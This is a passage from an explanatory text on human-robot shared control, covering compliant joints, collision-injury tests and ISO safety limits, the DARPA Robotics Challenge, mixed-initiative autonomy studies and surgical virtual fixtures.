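*Series elastic actuators for high fidelity force control* (Pratt, Krupp and Morse, 2002) later recommended these actuators for legged robots and exoskeletons as well as arms.

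### Joints and software that change their stiffness

A spring soft enough for safe contact is too soft for threading a needle. A *variable-stiffness joint* avoids this problem by having opposing forces pull on it, as the biceps and triceps pull on an elbow. In a common design, two motors each pull through a spring, and when both pull harder, the joint becomes stiffer without moving.

This works only with springs that stiffen as they stretch. Suppose each spring pulls with a force c·s², where s is its stretch, and the motors have stretched both by s₀. If something moves the joint by x, one spring stretches further and the other slackens, and the force pulling the joint back is

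c(s₀ + x)² − c(s₀ − x)² = 4c·s₀·x

The joint's stiffness is therefore 4c·s₀, so doubling the initial stretch, s₀, doubles the stiffness. With ordinary springs, whose force is proportional to stretch, s₀ cancels out and pulling harder doesn't change the stiffness. The drawback is that every joint needs a second motor and more moving parts.

Software can produce a similar effect with ordinary motors. In 1985 Neville Hogan, an engineer at MIT, set out *impedance control*, in which the designer specifies how the arm should respond to being moved, rather than a position it must hold at any cost. Impedance is the relation between how far and how fast something moves the arm and the force with which the arm pushes back. The usual choice is an imaginary spring and damper:

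F = K(x_target − x) + D(v_target − v)

K is the stiffness, D is the damping, x is the arm's position and v is its velocity. If K is 800 N/m and the target is not moving, a person who holds the arm 5 cm from the target feels a steady 40 N. If D is 60 N·s/m, moving the arm farther away at 0.2 m/s adds 12 N. The position controller in the earlier example would push with 2,500 N at the same distance. Robots that cannot control force well can use the reverse method, *admittance control*, which measures the push and calculates how far the arm should move in response.

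Software can change the stiffness almost instantly and set it separately for each direction. An arm wiping a table can be soft towards the surface, so that it doesn't press too hard, and firm along it, so that it keeps to its path. But software responds only after a sensor has registered the contact, and it can't remove the inertia of the rotor and gears during the first few milliseconds. A physical spring responds immediately and still works if the computer crashes. Some arms combine the two. DLR's lightweight arm has gears and torque sensors that flex slightly, and software that uses those sensors to add more give.

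### Stiffness as a way to divide control

A compliant arm also shares control with whoever is holding it. Suppose the robot tries to keep its gripper at 0 m with a stiffness of 800 N/m, while a person tries to pull it to 0.10 m. The person's arm acts roughly like a spring too, say with a stiffness of 200 N/m. The gripper settles where the two forces balance:

x = (200 × 0.10 + 800 × 0) / (200 + 800) = 0.02 m

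At that point the person is 8 cm short of their goal and pulls with 16 N, and the robot is 2 cm from its own and pulls back with 16 N. The result is a weighted average of the two goals, as in policy blending, with the robot's share set by the stiffnesses:

a = K_robot / (K_robot + K_person) = 800 / 1,000 = 0.8

If the software lowers the robot's stiffness to 50 N/m, the robot's share falls to 0.2. The gripper then settles at 0.08 m, and the person needs only 4 N to hold it there. Stiffness is therefore a form of arbitration, because lowering it gives the person more control over the arm.

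A person holding a compliant arm can change where the gripper ends up without any help from the software, unlike the joystick user who held the stick all the way back while the arm crept forward. Tensing their muscles until their own arm reaches a stiffness of 800 N/m would bring the gripper to 0.05 m. They could also pull as if aiming for 0.50 m, which would bring it to 0.10 m with a force of 80 N. The robot doesn't have to infer what they want, and this works whether its target came from another person or a fully autonomous planner. A robot can therefore do all its own planning and still let people move it out of the way.

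Some researchers divide control by scaling the forces instead. In *Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration* (2026), a simulation study, the software takes a weighted average of the person's torque and the robot's, giving the person less weight when their estimated attention and trust fall. This is simple when the person's command comes through a sensor. But when someone is holding the arm, their full force acts on it, so the motors would have to push back to reduce the person's share.

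A compliant joint yields the same way to a deliberate pull and an accidental bump, but an arm carrying hot soup shouldn't yield much to either. Someone still has to choose the stiffness for each task.

### Crash tests with robots

By the early 2000s, some researchers expected softer joints to make collisions much safer. They reasoned that a soft joint would disconnect the heavy motor from the arm during an impact, so that only the light outer part would strike the person. Haddadin's group at DLR tested this with car crash-test equipment at ADAC, the German automobile club.

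Haddadin and colleagues drove DLR's 14 kg lightweight arm into the head, neck and chest of a standard crash-test dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s. In the head tests, the arm's impact was like that of a free mass of about 4 kg. Every injury measure stayed in the lowest quarter of the safest band used for rating cars. They then tried the arm on a volunteer, at up to 2.7 m/s against the chest, abdomen and shoulder and up to 1.5 m/s against the head. The volunteer was unhurt, even though the arm kept following its programmed path after contact.

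The joints' softness had little to do with this. A blow to the head at 2 m/s was over in 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the torque in the joint had begun to rise. In simulations of the same blow with three joint stiffnesses, at and below that of the real arm, a standard measure of head injury was 28.8 each time. The arm's slight natural flex was already enough to isolate the motor from the impact.

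Collision detection didn't help either, because the motors couldn't take the energy out of the arm quickly enough, even when an accelerometer at the point of impact triggered the response. Soft padding on the outside did reduce the force.

These results apply to hard contact with a robot arm that is already light and slightly flexible, not to a very stiff, heavy industrial robot. A softer joint might still reduce the force on a softer part of the body, such as a person's arm, where contact lasts longer. Springs in the joints also protect the robot, whose joints exceeded their torque limits in impacts at 1 m/s and above. But a spring can store energy and release it, moving the robot arm faster than its motor could. Since speed mattered most in these impacts, Haddadin and colleagues warn that a compliant joint may be more dangerous than a stiff one in the worst case.

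The robot's mass mattered less than the group had expected. They repeated the head impacts with industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, and at speeds up to 2 m/s even impacts with the heaviest stayed in the safest band for head injury. Once a robot is much heavier than a head, extra mass adds almost nothing to the blow because the head bounces away, so being hit by a very heavy robot at 2 m/s is much like running into a wall at that speed.

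Car-crash measures, however, are designed to detect life-threatening injuries, and they miss lesser ones. The group's deliberately cautious simulations suggested that a heavy robot could break most facial bones at speeds between 0.5 and 1 m/s. In *The “DLR Crash Report”*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues described later tests with complete dummies, which showed that the chest was also vulnerable. At around 4 m/s, the two largest robots compressed it by a potentially lethal amount even though the dummy was free to move, because the torso was too heavy to be pushed away in time.

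A body trapped against a wall or table can't bounce away, so the robot's mass becomes decisive. *Requirements for Safe Robots* simulated each robot striking a trapped head at 2 m/s and then braking as hard as it could.

| Robot's weight | Peak force on the upper jaw | Peak force on the forehead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg (DLR arm) | 1.2 kN | 3.5 kN |
| 54 kg | 2.2 kN | 6.9 kN |
| 235 kg | 5.1 kN | 16.3 kN |
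| 2,350 kg | 23.6 kN | 86.3 kN |

All four would break the upper jaw, which the group assumed could withstand 0.66 kN, and all except the DLR arm would break the forehead. At 1 m/s, the DLR arm's force on the jaw reached 0.6 kN, just under the assumed limit.

A light arm can also do harm while moving slowly. Its joints gain leverage as it straightens, much as a person's legs can push hardest when they are nearly straight. In theory, the force has no upper limit. A perfectly rigid version of the DLR arm would become dangerous to a trapped jaw while still more than 27 cm short of full extension.

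Collision detection, which was useless in a fast blow, works well here because the force builds up slowly. With the robot set to react at a tenth of its maximum torque, the danger zone shrank to about 2 cm. In the dummy tests, the actual arm, which is slightly flexible, never exceeded the tolerance of the head or chest. It squeezed the chest by up to 12 mm, more than twice as much as in the free impacts, but the force dropped quickly once the software detected the contact.

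None of this covers sharp objects, which need far less force to cause injury. *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) examined tools that a robot might hold, using biological tissue for validation. In a preliminary test, the robot pushed a kitchen knife into silicone at 0.25 m/s, the speed the safety standard then recommended for robots working near people. When the robot didn't react to the collision, the blade went in 35 mm, at a force of 220 N. A limit based on blunt impacts would be far too high for a robot using a knife.

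### Limits for each part of the body

That speed came from the 2006 edition of ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It allowed people and robots to work together if the robot met one of three limits: a speed of 0.25 m/s, a power of 80 W or a force of 150 N. Haddadin and colleagues objected that these limits were more than ten times stricter than necessary for blunt impacts, but not strict enough for some sharp tools.

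In 2016, ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which set separate force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* (2026), Matthias Umbreit, who works on ISO's robotics committee, distinguishes *quasi-static* contact, which traps a part of the body, from *transient* contact, which only pushes it aside. He also explains that force limits usually determine what is safe for broad surfaces such as a padded arm, and pressure limits for edges and corners. A force of 280 N spread over 10 cm² is a pressure of 28 N/cm², but concentrated on 0.2 cm² it is 1,400 N/cm².

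For the hand, the 2016 specification allows 140 N if the robot traps it and twice that, 280 N, if the hand can move away. A robot's programmer needs a speed rather than a force, and an energy balance converts one into the other. The hand and the robot act as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the give of the hand's tissue. When the spring is fully compressed, the two are moving together, so the spring has absorbed only the energy of their motion relative to each other. That energy is ½μv², where v is the speed at which they meet and μ is the *reduced mass*:

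μ = (m_hand × m_robot) / (m_hand + m_robot)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with a force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

½μv² = F²/2k, so v = F/√(μk)

The specification models the hand as a mass of 0.6 kg with a stiffness (k) of 75,000 N/m. The robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 12 kg. The reduced mass (μ) of the hand and robot is then 0.57 kg, and √(μk) is about 207 kg/s. Dividing the force limit of 280 N by this gives a speed limit of 1.35 m/s, more than five times the old limit of 0.25 m/s.

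By the same formula, even an infinitely heavy robot could move at 1.32 m/s, because the light hand recoils. Padding that makes the contact four times softer doubles the permitted speed. Trapping makes much more difference. A trapped hand can't recoil, so the whole 12 kg counts and the force limit drops to 140 N, which reduces the permitted speed to 0.15 m/s. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact.

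A robot's effective mass changes as it bends and stretches, so a single speed limit is too slow for some poses or too fast for others. *On making robots understand safety* (2012) describes software that recalculates the limit as the robot moves, using injury data and the effective mass, speed and shape of each part that might strike someone.

The figures for the body are less certain than the formula. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports preliminary tests with pigs' feet in place of human hands, because there was too little systematic data on soft-tissue injuries when the hand can move away. Without such data, a limit may be stricter than necessary. The limits also mainly cover collisions. Jafari, Zafar and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Enabling human–robot teaming through haptic feedback*, find the guidance less explicit for sustained contact, such as when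 a person and a robot carry a bulky object together. Comfort and posture then matter as well as peak force.

In February 2025 ISO published a thorough revision of ISO 10218, and Part 2 now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066. ANSI still offers the 2016 version of ISO/TS 15066 alongside the new standards in its *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* package. The revision also creates a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their control systems have to meet less demanding requirements.

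The new ISO standard applies only to industrial robots. Part 1 (2025) excludes household products, medical robots and aids for people with physical impairments, so it doesn't cover an arm on a wheelchair, even though such an arm may work closer to a person's face than factory robots do.

### Robots that can fall over

When something goes wrong with a robot arm fixed to the floor, the usual response is to cut the power and apply the brakes. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting it may make the robot fall on someone nearby. This makes it hard to meet Zilberstein's requirement that a machine always wait for help in a safe state.

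A robot's fall can easily be worse than a blow from its arm. Suppose a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid pole pivoting at its feet. When its head has dropped to a height of 1 m, the head is moving at about 4.5 m/s, more than twice the speed at which DLR's blunt impacts were relatively harmless. The robot can also pin someone to the floor. Soft arms don't prevent this, and the legs can't go soft because they hold the robot up. A robot that detects a fault early enough could crouch before it cuts the power. The alternative is to keep people beyond its falling distance, which defeats much of the purpose of building a robot to work beside them.

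Existing standards don't fully cover industrial robots that move around and balance themselves. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial settings. ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, which still has to go through a wider consultation before publication. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

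The draft applies only to workplaces that restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so it doesn't cover a household humanoid steered by a remote worker on either count. China is working on its own rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft government plan to complete at least 100 standards by 2028, including standards for safety and for grading the robots' capabilities.

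In the European Union, the law will change before the standard is ready. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, and according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), changes to the EU AI Act's timetable don't delay it. Manufacturers can most easily show that a machine meets EU safety requirements by following a *harmonised standard*, which the EU has officially recognised for that purpose. The EU recognised the new ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the Machinery Directive, which the regulation will replace.

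No harmonised standard yet fully defines what counts as safe for walking humanoids. In September 2026, ISO 25785-1 had no publication date, and a new edition of ISO 13482 was awaiting final approval. A manufacturer that sells a walking robot in Europe early in 2027 will therefore have to do more itself to prove that the robot is safe. Le Fil Robotique adds that the applicable standard depends on the robot's use rather than its shape, so the same humanoid may come under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot. Buyers need to decide where and with whom the robot will work before they can tell which rules it has to meet.

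## Disaster robots whose autonomy changes with the task and the radio link

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan and caused three meltdowns. Plant workers sent robots into the buildings to look for damage and measure radiation. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes how these workers had only brief training and steered the robots for hours in protective suits, sometimes while radiation alarms sounded. The robots had some autonomous functions, but nobody trusted those functions enough to use them, so the workers teleoperated the robots throughout.

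The disaster prompted the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to launch the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that could work where people can't safely go. DARPA wanted people without specialist training to be able to supervise such robots, even over a poor radio link.

### The finals of 2015

Twenty-three teams competed in the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, move an electrical plug to another socket, cross rubble and climb stairs. In the previous round, in 2013, the robots had power cords, communication cables and ropes to catch them if they fell. DARPA removed all three for the finals.

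The organisers also degraded the radio link on purpose. One connection was always on, but it carried only roughly 9,600 bits a second. At that speed, a 50-kilobyte camera image takes about 42 seconds to arrive. A command to place a foot at a given position and angle needs only six numbers, which take 0.02 seconds to send at 32 bits each. An operator could therefore send the robot a target at any time, even when the link was too slow to watch it move. The New York Times' *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize* (2015) reported that robots often stood still for minutes until the connection improved.

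Only three teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report. DRC-Hubo, a robot from the South Korean university KAIST, won with a time of under 45 minutes, according to KAIST (2015). The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) came second in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. According to Robohub, ten teams earned more than half the points, compared with three of 16 in the easier 2013 round.

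### How the teams divided the work

Some Japanese newspapers blamed Japan's disappointing results on its robots having too little autonomy. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues tested this explanation in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* by asking the teams how much autonomy they had used. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, and the leading teams had divided the work between operators and robots in much the same way.

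To turn a valve, for example, the operator marked it in a camera image or a laser scan. On many teams, software then used the robot's sensors to work out the valve's exact position and size. It put these figures into a plan that engineers had written for turning valves, calculated the arm's movements and carried them out while another program kept the robot balanced. If everything went well, the operator usually had to do nothing else.

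Similarly, when the robot walked, the software planned and controlled the steps, and the operator could correct them. In IHMC's interface for an earlier, simulated round, the operator dragged a marker to the destination and the software laid out footsteps on a laser map of the ground. Each footstep's colour showed how risky it looked.

This is supervisory control, but operators also wanted to be able to step in at lower levels. They wanted to switch quickly between choosing a whole task, marking a grasp, moving the hand a few centimetres and turning a single joint. No robot had enough autonomy to take an instruction such as "turn valve 204", find the valve on a map and choose a suitable method. Most had only one plan for each task.

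A robot can sometimes work over a poor link without more autonomy. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) reports in *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017) that its team could keep the robot's autonomy low in the simulated round by sending the operator only the most useful information. For the finals, the one-hour limit and the restricted link led the team to add autonomy, including computer vision that helped the operator find objects.

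Few teams seem to have prepared for the link to fail where the organisers had promised a good one. Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, lost at least six minutes in front of the stairs when its link failed. Carnegie Mellon's other entry, CHIMP, lost its link while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues point out that CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself, or even driven the whole course. The team had judged this autonomy unnecessary with a good link, but it would have been valuable as soon as the link failed.

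### Falls, bugs and operator errors

CHIMP fell, though it moved on tracks and its team had not expected to worry about falls. Its operators had been trying for a fast time. WPI-CMU's two-legged robot stayed upright on both days. Its operators had put completing the tasks first, and they finished one run with about 30 seconds left.

This led to an argument about whether speed had caused CHIMP's fall. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot in the finals had lost its balance because it moved too fast. The time pressure did affect the operators, though. Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

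IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day. It first fell while stepping down from a flat concrete block to a tilted one, when its rear ankle reached the end of its range and it toppled backwards. The operators had settings for steps like this, which made the robot lean forward and stand taller, but they hadn't realised this step needed them. The second fall was on the stairs, and IHMC attributes it to rushing, a programming bug and wobbling that probably resulted from the first fall. The next day the team went more slowly and completed all the tasks.

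IHMC, WPI-CMU and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology all had bugs that extensive testing on replica courses had missed. Small physical differences also caused problems. KAIST's robot had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it practised with, and another robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by 4 cm.

Operator errors are hard to separate from design errors. The operators caused IHMC's first fall by choosing the wrong settings, but software that checked the ankle's limits could have blocked the step or changed the settings. The evidence is also imperfect because it comes from videos and from what teams chose to report about themselves. Still, it is striking that skilled operators on the top six teams made serious mistakes after months of practice.

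WPI-CMU's robot stayed upright partly because its software could interrupt both the operator and itself. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, explains that the software looked for signs of a coming failure, stopped the robot and let the operator intervene.

The warning was based on the *capture point*, the place where a robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. For a simple model of a walking robot, this is

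x_capture = x + v × √(h/g)

Here x is the position of the robot's centre of mass, v is its speed, h is its height above the ground and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the centre of mass is 1 m high, 5 cm behind the robot's toes, and moving forward at 0.3 m/s. The capture point is then 9.6 cm ahead of the centre of mass and 4.6 cm beyond the toes. The robot will fall unless it takes a step or something else stops it, even though its centre of mass is still above its feet.

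WPI-CMU's version also accounted for outside forces, such as a wall pushing back on a drill. When the robot nearly pushed itself over during one drilling task, the software froze it and the operator moved it back to a safe position. Freezing works well when both feet are planted, but in the middle of a step it could cause a fall. The capture point also moves a lot during normal walking, so false alarms are more likely then.

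IHMC added a co-pilot to help prevent operator errors. The co-pilot kept a checklist of mistakes from practice runs, called out reminders and stepped in when the main operator was about to make an error. From data it collected on this, the team concluded that a co-pilot could prevent many failures. Atkeson and colleagues likewise concluded that the most cost-effective way to improve these robots was to improve how people interacted with them. They wanted simple controls, ideally a large green button to go and an even larger red one to stop.

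The contest did not produce robots that the Fukushima workers could have used after brief training, and Atkeson's group thought none of them could have coped with the real site. Many of the robots needed people to pick them up or free them, which would be dangerous or impossible in a radioactive building. Of the robots that attempted every task, only CHIMP and WPI-CMU's got through both days without such help.

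No team's robot steadied itself the way people do, by holding the stair railing or putting a hand on a wall while crossing the rubble. IHMC had considered using the railing, but its robot's arms had faulty force sensors and a lot of friction, which made it hard to make them compliant. A stiff arm can push the robot off balance when its body sways.

### Designing for mutual help

IHMC's researchers had a broader theory of how people and robots should work together. Engineers usually divide a job into tasks and give each to either the person or the machine. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that this neglects how one side's work affects the other's. Changing who does a task also changes what each side needs to know about the other.

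*Coactive design* starts from these connections. For each step of a task, designers work out what knowledge, skills and resources it requires, whether the person or the robot has them, and how each could help the other. Johnson and colleagues call the need for help a hard dependency when the help is essential, as when a robot can't recognise a valve and someone has to point it out. In a soft dependency, help isn't essential but would improve the result. For instance, a robot may plan its own footsteps well enough, while a person watching can see that one of the blocks is loose. A designer who asks only whether the robot can plan footsteps might give it the whole task and leave the person no way to change where it steps.

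Johnson and colleagues set three requirements for this kind of teamwork: observability, predictability and directability. In the footstep example, the operator needs to see what the robot has detected, know where it will step next and be able to change that step. The robot needs similar information about the operator. If the operator wants it to walk around a puddle, it may keep planning the direct route unless it has some way to learn this.

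Each form of help creates more work for the designer. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a blind person with a guide dog. The person needs the dog to find a safe path, but then needs a way to tell it where to go.

After the finals, IHMC built this approach into the robot's more autonomous behaviours. If the operator notices a badly placed footstep while the robot is walking by itself, they can pause the robot, move the step and let it continue without starting again. If the robot is searching a cluttered room for an object the operator can already see, the operator can point out the object. The robot then works out how to pick it up, which it does better than the operator.

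IHMC came first in the simulated round of the challenge and second in both physical rounds. These results are encouraging for coactive design but aren't a controlled test of it, because the team also had excellent walking software and practised several times a day before the finals.

### Letting either side change the mode

In most of these robots, the operator decided when to change the level of autonomy. But an operator who is busy or cut off may not notice that the robot needs help. Chiou and colleagues tested letting software change the level too.

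They used a small wheeled robot with two modes. In one, the operator drove it with a joypad. In the other, the operator clicked on a map and the robot drove there by itself. The software compared the robot's progress towards its destination with that of an ideal planner that faced no unexpected obstacles or sensor errors. The gap between the two speeds, up to a maximum of 0.1 m/s, was the error, e. Because robots often slow down briefly for good reasons, the software smoothed the error over time:

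E_new = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × E_old

When the smoothed error, E, rose above about 0.07 m/s, the software switched to the other mode. If a robot that has been driving perfectly suddenly stops, the switch takes about 20 updates. The group chose these values by replaying recordings of earlier drivers and finding which ones best matched the moments when those drivers had changed modes themselves. The software made an exception for reversing, since a robot that is backing up is probably getting out of trouble.

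Sixteen people, mostly male students in their early twenties, drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one part of the maze, false sensor readings disrupted the robot's own navigation. In another, the driver was distracted by having to compare pictures of rotated objects. Each person completed one run in which only the software could change modes and one in which the driver could too. The researchers compared these runs with ones from seven months earlier, when the same people had driven the robot and only they could change modes.

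| Who could change the mode | Average driving time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 418.5 s | 43.6 |
| Software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 |
| Both | 374.2 s | 33.2 |

The software helped most obviously when people were distracted. They finished the picture task as quickly as when they had nothing else to do, and one participant said that a neglected robot would "at least" do something meaningful. But everyone had driven the person-only runs first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The comparison between the other two conditions is fairer because the researchers varied the order of those runs.

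When the operator and the software could both change the mode, they made an average of 13.6 changes per run, of which the software made only 1.3. When only the software could change the mode, it made about three changes per run. People who switched often in one experiment also tended to do so in the other, which suggests that many of their changes reflected habit more than need.

The second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, searched three areas for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After each area, participants had to sketch their findings on a floor plan. An unexpected box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

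This time, the runs took an average of 366.3 seconds by joypad alone, 327.9 seconds when the person could change modes, and 349.5 seconds when the software could change them too. The improvement from letting the person change modes was statistically significant. When both could change modes, the average time did not differ significantly from either of the others.

The group thought the main problem was a *conflict for control*. Some drivers moved closer to a hazard sign to read it, or took their time getting past the box. The software detected only that the robot had stopped making progress towards its destination, so it switched to autonomous driving. The driver, who hadn't finished, switched back. A delay of a couple of seconds between the software's interventions did not prevent these struggles, and several participants called the software intrusive.

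The number of mode changes fits this explanation. When only the person could change modes, there were 9.1 changes per run. When the software could too, there were 15.1, with 3.4 made by the software and 11.7 by the person. The person's 2.6 extra changes are about what one would expect if people were reversing most of the software's changes. Runs with more interventions by the software also took longer, but the experiment can't show whether the interventions slowed the runs or the software stepped in more often for drivers who were already struggling.

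Raising the error threshold would reduce conflicts, but it would also delay help for a driver who really was distracted. Chiou and colleagues would prefer software that infers what the driver is trying to do, much as an assistive arm infers which cup its user wants. They also suggest that the software explain its reasons and let the driver refuse a change in the middle of a manoeuvre. Software that can take over may still be useful when the driver cannot act, such as after a lost connection, but neither experiment tested this.

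### When the robot makes mistakes

An operator also has to decide how much to leave to a robot that sometimes gets things wrong. In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023), 13 people used a remote arm to sort three objects into coloured boxes. In one arrangement, the person moved the arm near an object or box and pressed a button, and the robot did the precise grasping or placing. The group calls this shared control, though it is closer to the traded control in the cup example. In the other arrangement, called supervisory control, the robot also did the reaching and carrying.

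When the robot was reliable, the task took 116 seconds with manual control, 83 with shared control and 44 with supervisory control. Twelve of the 13 participants liked supervisory control best. They were also much less engaged when using it, looking at the relevant parts of the screen only 48% of the time, compared with 71% with manual control.

The group then programmed the robot to make between one and three errors in the six actions of each run. These included sequence errors, such as picking up the wrong object, and movement errors, such as closing the gripper slightly to one side. People could prevent an error only if they intervened before the action was complete.

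More errors generally meant slower runs and more physical effort. Even so, when asked what they would choose if errors were frequent, five people still preferred supervisory control, while five preferred to work by hand. Twelve of the 13 were more willing to use the robot's help if it made movement errors rather than sequence errors, which took more effort to correct.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that making errors easy to undo can be as useful as making them rarer. They don't show that operators should tolerate an unreliable robot in a disaster, because the participants were sorting small objects in a laboratory with no deadline, and most were experienced video-game players. At the DARPA finals, a single bad step could damage the robot and delay the team by several minutes.

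### Handing control back to the robot

After taking over from a robot, a person usually wants it to resume the task. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center explained in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (1997) that this can go wrong because the robot doesn't know what the person has changed or which parts of the task are complete. The person may have forgotten to secure a fastener that the robot is relying on, or put down a tool at a slightly different angle from the one it expects.

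They solved this by having the robot keep track of the task while the person was in control. The software already used sensors to check whether the robot's own actions had worked, and it could run the same checks on the person's actions. It could then tick off each step and move to the next only after detecting the expected result.

The group tried this in a simulated space station, where a robot had to pick up a light with its left arm. The operator took control for the grasp but moved the right arm by mistake and picked up a fire extinguisher. The software continued to wait for the left arm. After the operator corrected the mistake, the robot took over and put the light away. The software also detected that the right arm was holding something, because the programmers had set it to check every arm after a manual grasp.

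That last check worked only because someone had foreseen the mistake. Checking everything after each takeover would be slow, so the robot checked only what the person had probably affected. The group also wanted regular scans for unexpected changes and a way for people to tell the robot about things its sensors couldn't detect.

Newer systems have made part of this problem much easier. The automaton on DLR's wheelchair arm chooses each movement from wherever the user has left the arm, so it doesn't need to return to an old plan. In Assistron, the 2026 system that asks its user for help with grasps, the robot model works from current camera images when it takes control again, so the robot can detect a cup's new position if the user has moved it.

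Robots still have difficulty with changes that leave no visible trace. A loose bolt and a tight one may look the same, and a picture of a closed cupboard doesn't show whether someone has already put the medicine inside. A good view of the room also doesn't show what the person now wants. Chiou and colleagues' robot could locate itself on its map after a person had driven it, but its software still treated the old destination as the right one.

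IHMC's pause-and-correct method avoids some of this uncertainty because the operator changes the robot's plan directly. If the operator moves a footstep, the software gets that step's exact new position. The method doesn't help when the operator has moved the robot by joystick or changed something by hand.

Robots can also test things by touch. In later work, IHMC's humanoid shifted its weight within each new foothold to find which parts would support it, then adjusted its balance to use only those parts. The team tested this in a laboratory with good lighting and a reliable connection. A robot could check a person's work in a similar way, for example by pulling gently on a fastener before putting a load on it.

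## Surgical robots, from steady hands to automated steps

Like the disaster robots, the da Vinci surgical robot was first meant for remote work. According to *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions*, its developers wanted surgeons to use it to operate on wounded soldiers. They turned instead to keyhole surgery, in which a surgeon works through small openings with a camera and long, thin instruments. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) notes that surgeons carried out about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025.

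The da Vinci is a teleoperated robot. The surgeon sits at a console, watches the camera image and moves two hand controllers, and the instruments inside the patient copy the hand movements. Software makes the copied movements smaller and steadier. At a scale of 3:1, moving a hand 3 cm moves the instrument 1 cm, and a 0.6 mm slip becomes a 0.2 mm slip.

Filtering out tremor relies on the fact that hands tremble much faster than surgeons deliberately move them. A simple filter multiplies a movement that repeats f times a second by

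1 / √(1 + (f/f_c)²)

where f_c is a cut-off that the designer chooses. With a cut-off of 2 Hz, a tremor of 10 Hz shrinks to 20% of its size, while a deliberate movement of 0.5 Hz keeps 97%. The price is that the instrument lags about 0.08 seconds behind the hand. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) counts tremor reduction among the kinds of automation that are easiest to introduce. One reason is surely that no surgeon wants the tremor, so the software doesn't have to infer anybody's intention.

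### Boundaries that hold back the surgeon's hand

Software can also keep an instrument away from places where it could do harm, usually with a virtual fixture, the software wall or guide rail from the cup example. The engineer Louis Rosenberg developed virtual fixtures in the early 1990s. In surgery, a wall might surround a nerve or the part of a bone that should stay intact.

Suppose the instrument has reached a flat boundary with protected tissue below it. The surgeon commands a velocity v of (4, −3), meaning 4 mm/s to the right and 3 mm/s downwards. The software knows the direction n that points straight out of the protected region, here (0, 1). If v · n is negative, the command points into the region, and the software removes that part:

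v_allowed = v − (v · n) n

Here v · n is −3, so the allowed velocity is (4, −3) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 0). The instrument slides along the boundary at 4 mm/s. If the surgeon pulls upwards, v · n is positive and the software changes nothing. A guide rail instead keeps the part of the command that runs along the planned path and reduces the rest.

This is simple on a teleoperated robot, because the software can alter the command before the instrument moves. If the surgeon holds the tool directly, the motors have to push back. Stryker's Mako system, which surgeons use for knee and hip replacements, works this way. The surgeon plans the cuts on a scan, then moves a saw or burr mounted on a robotic arm. The arm moves freely inside the planned volume and resists at its edge, which keeps the cut within the plan while leaving its timing and speed to the surgeon.

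Such a wall gives slightly. If it has a stiffness of 20 N/mm, a surgeon who pushes with 30 N will go 1.5 mm past it. It is also only as accurate as the software's estimate of where the bone is. If that estimate is off by 2 mm, the arm will firmly hold the surgeon to a cut that is off by 2 mm.

Guides can make soft-tissue work easier too. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* describes a system by Marques Marinho and colleagues that restricts the instruments' movement while a surgeon loops the thread for a stitch during windpipe surgery on newborns. With the guidance, looping took less time and surgeons found it less physically demanding.

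### What regulators have cleared

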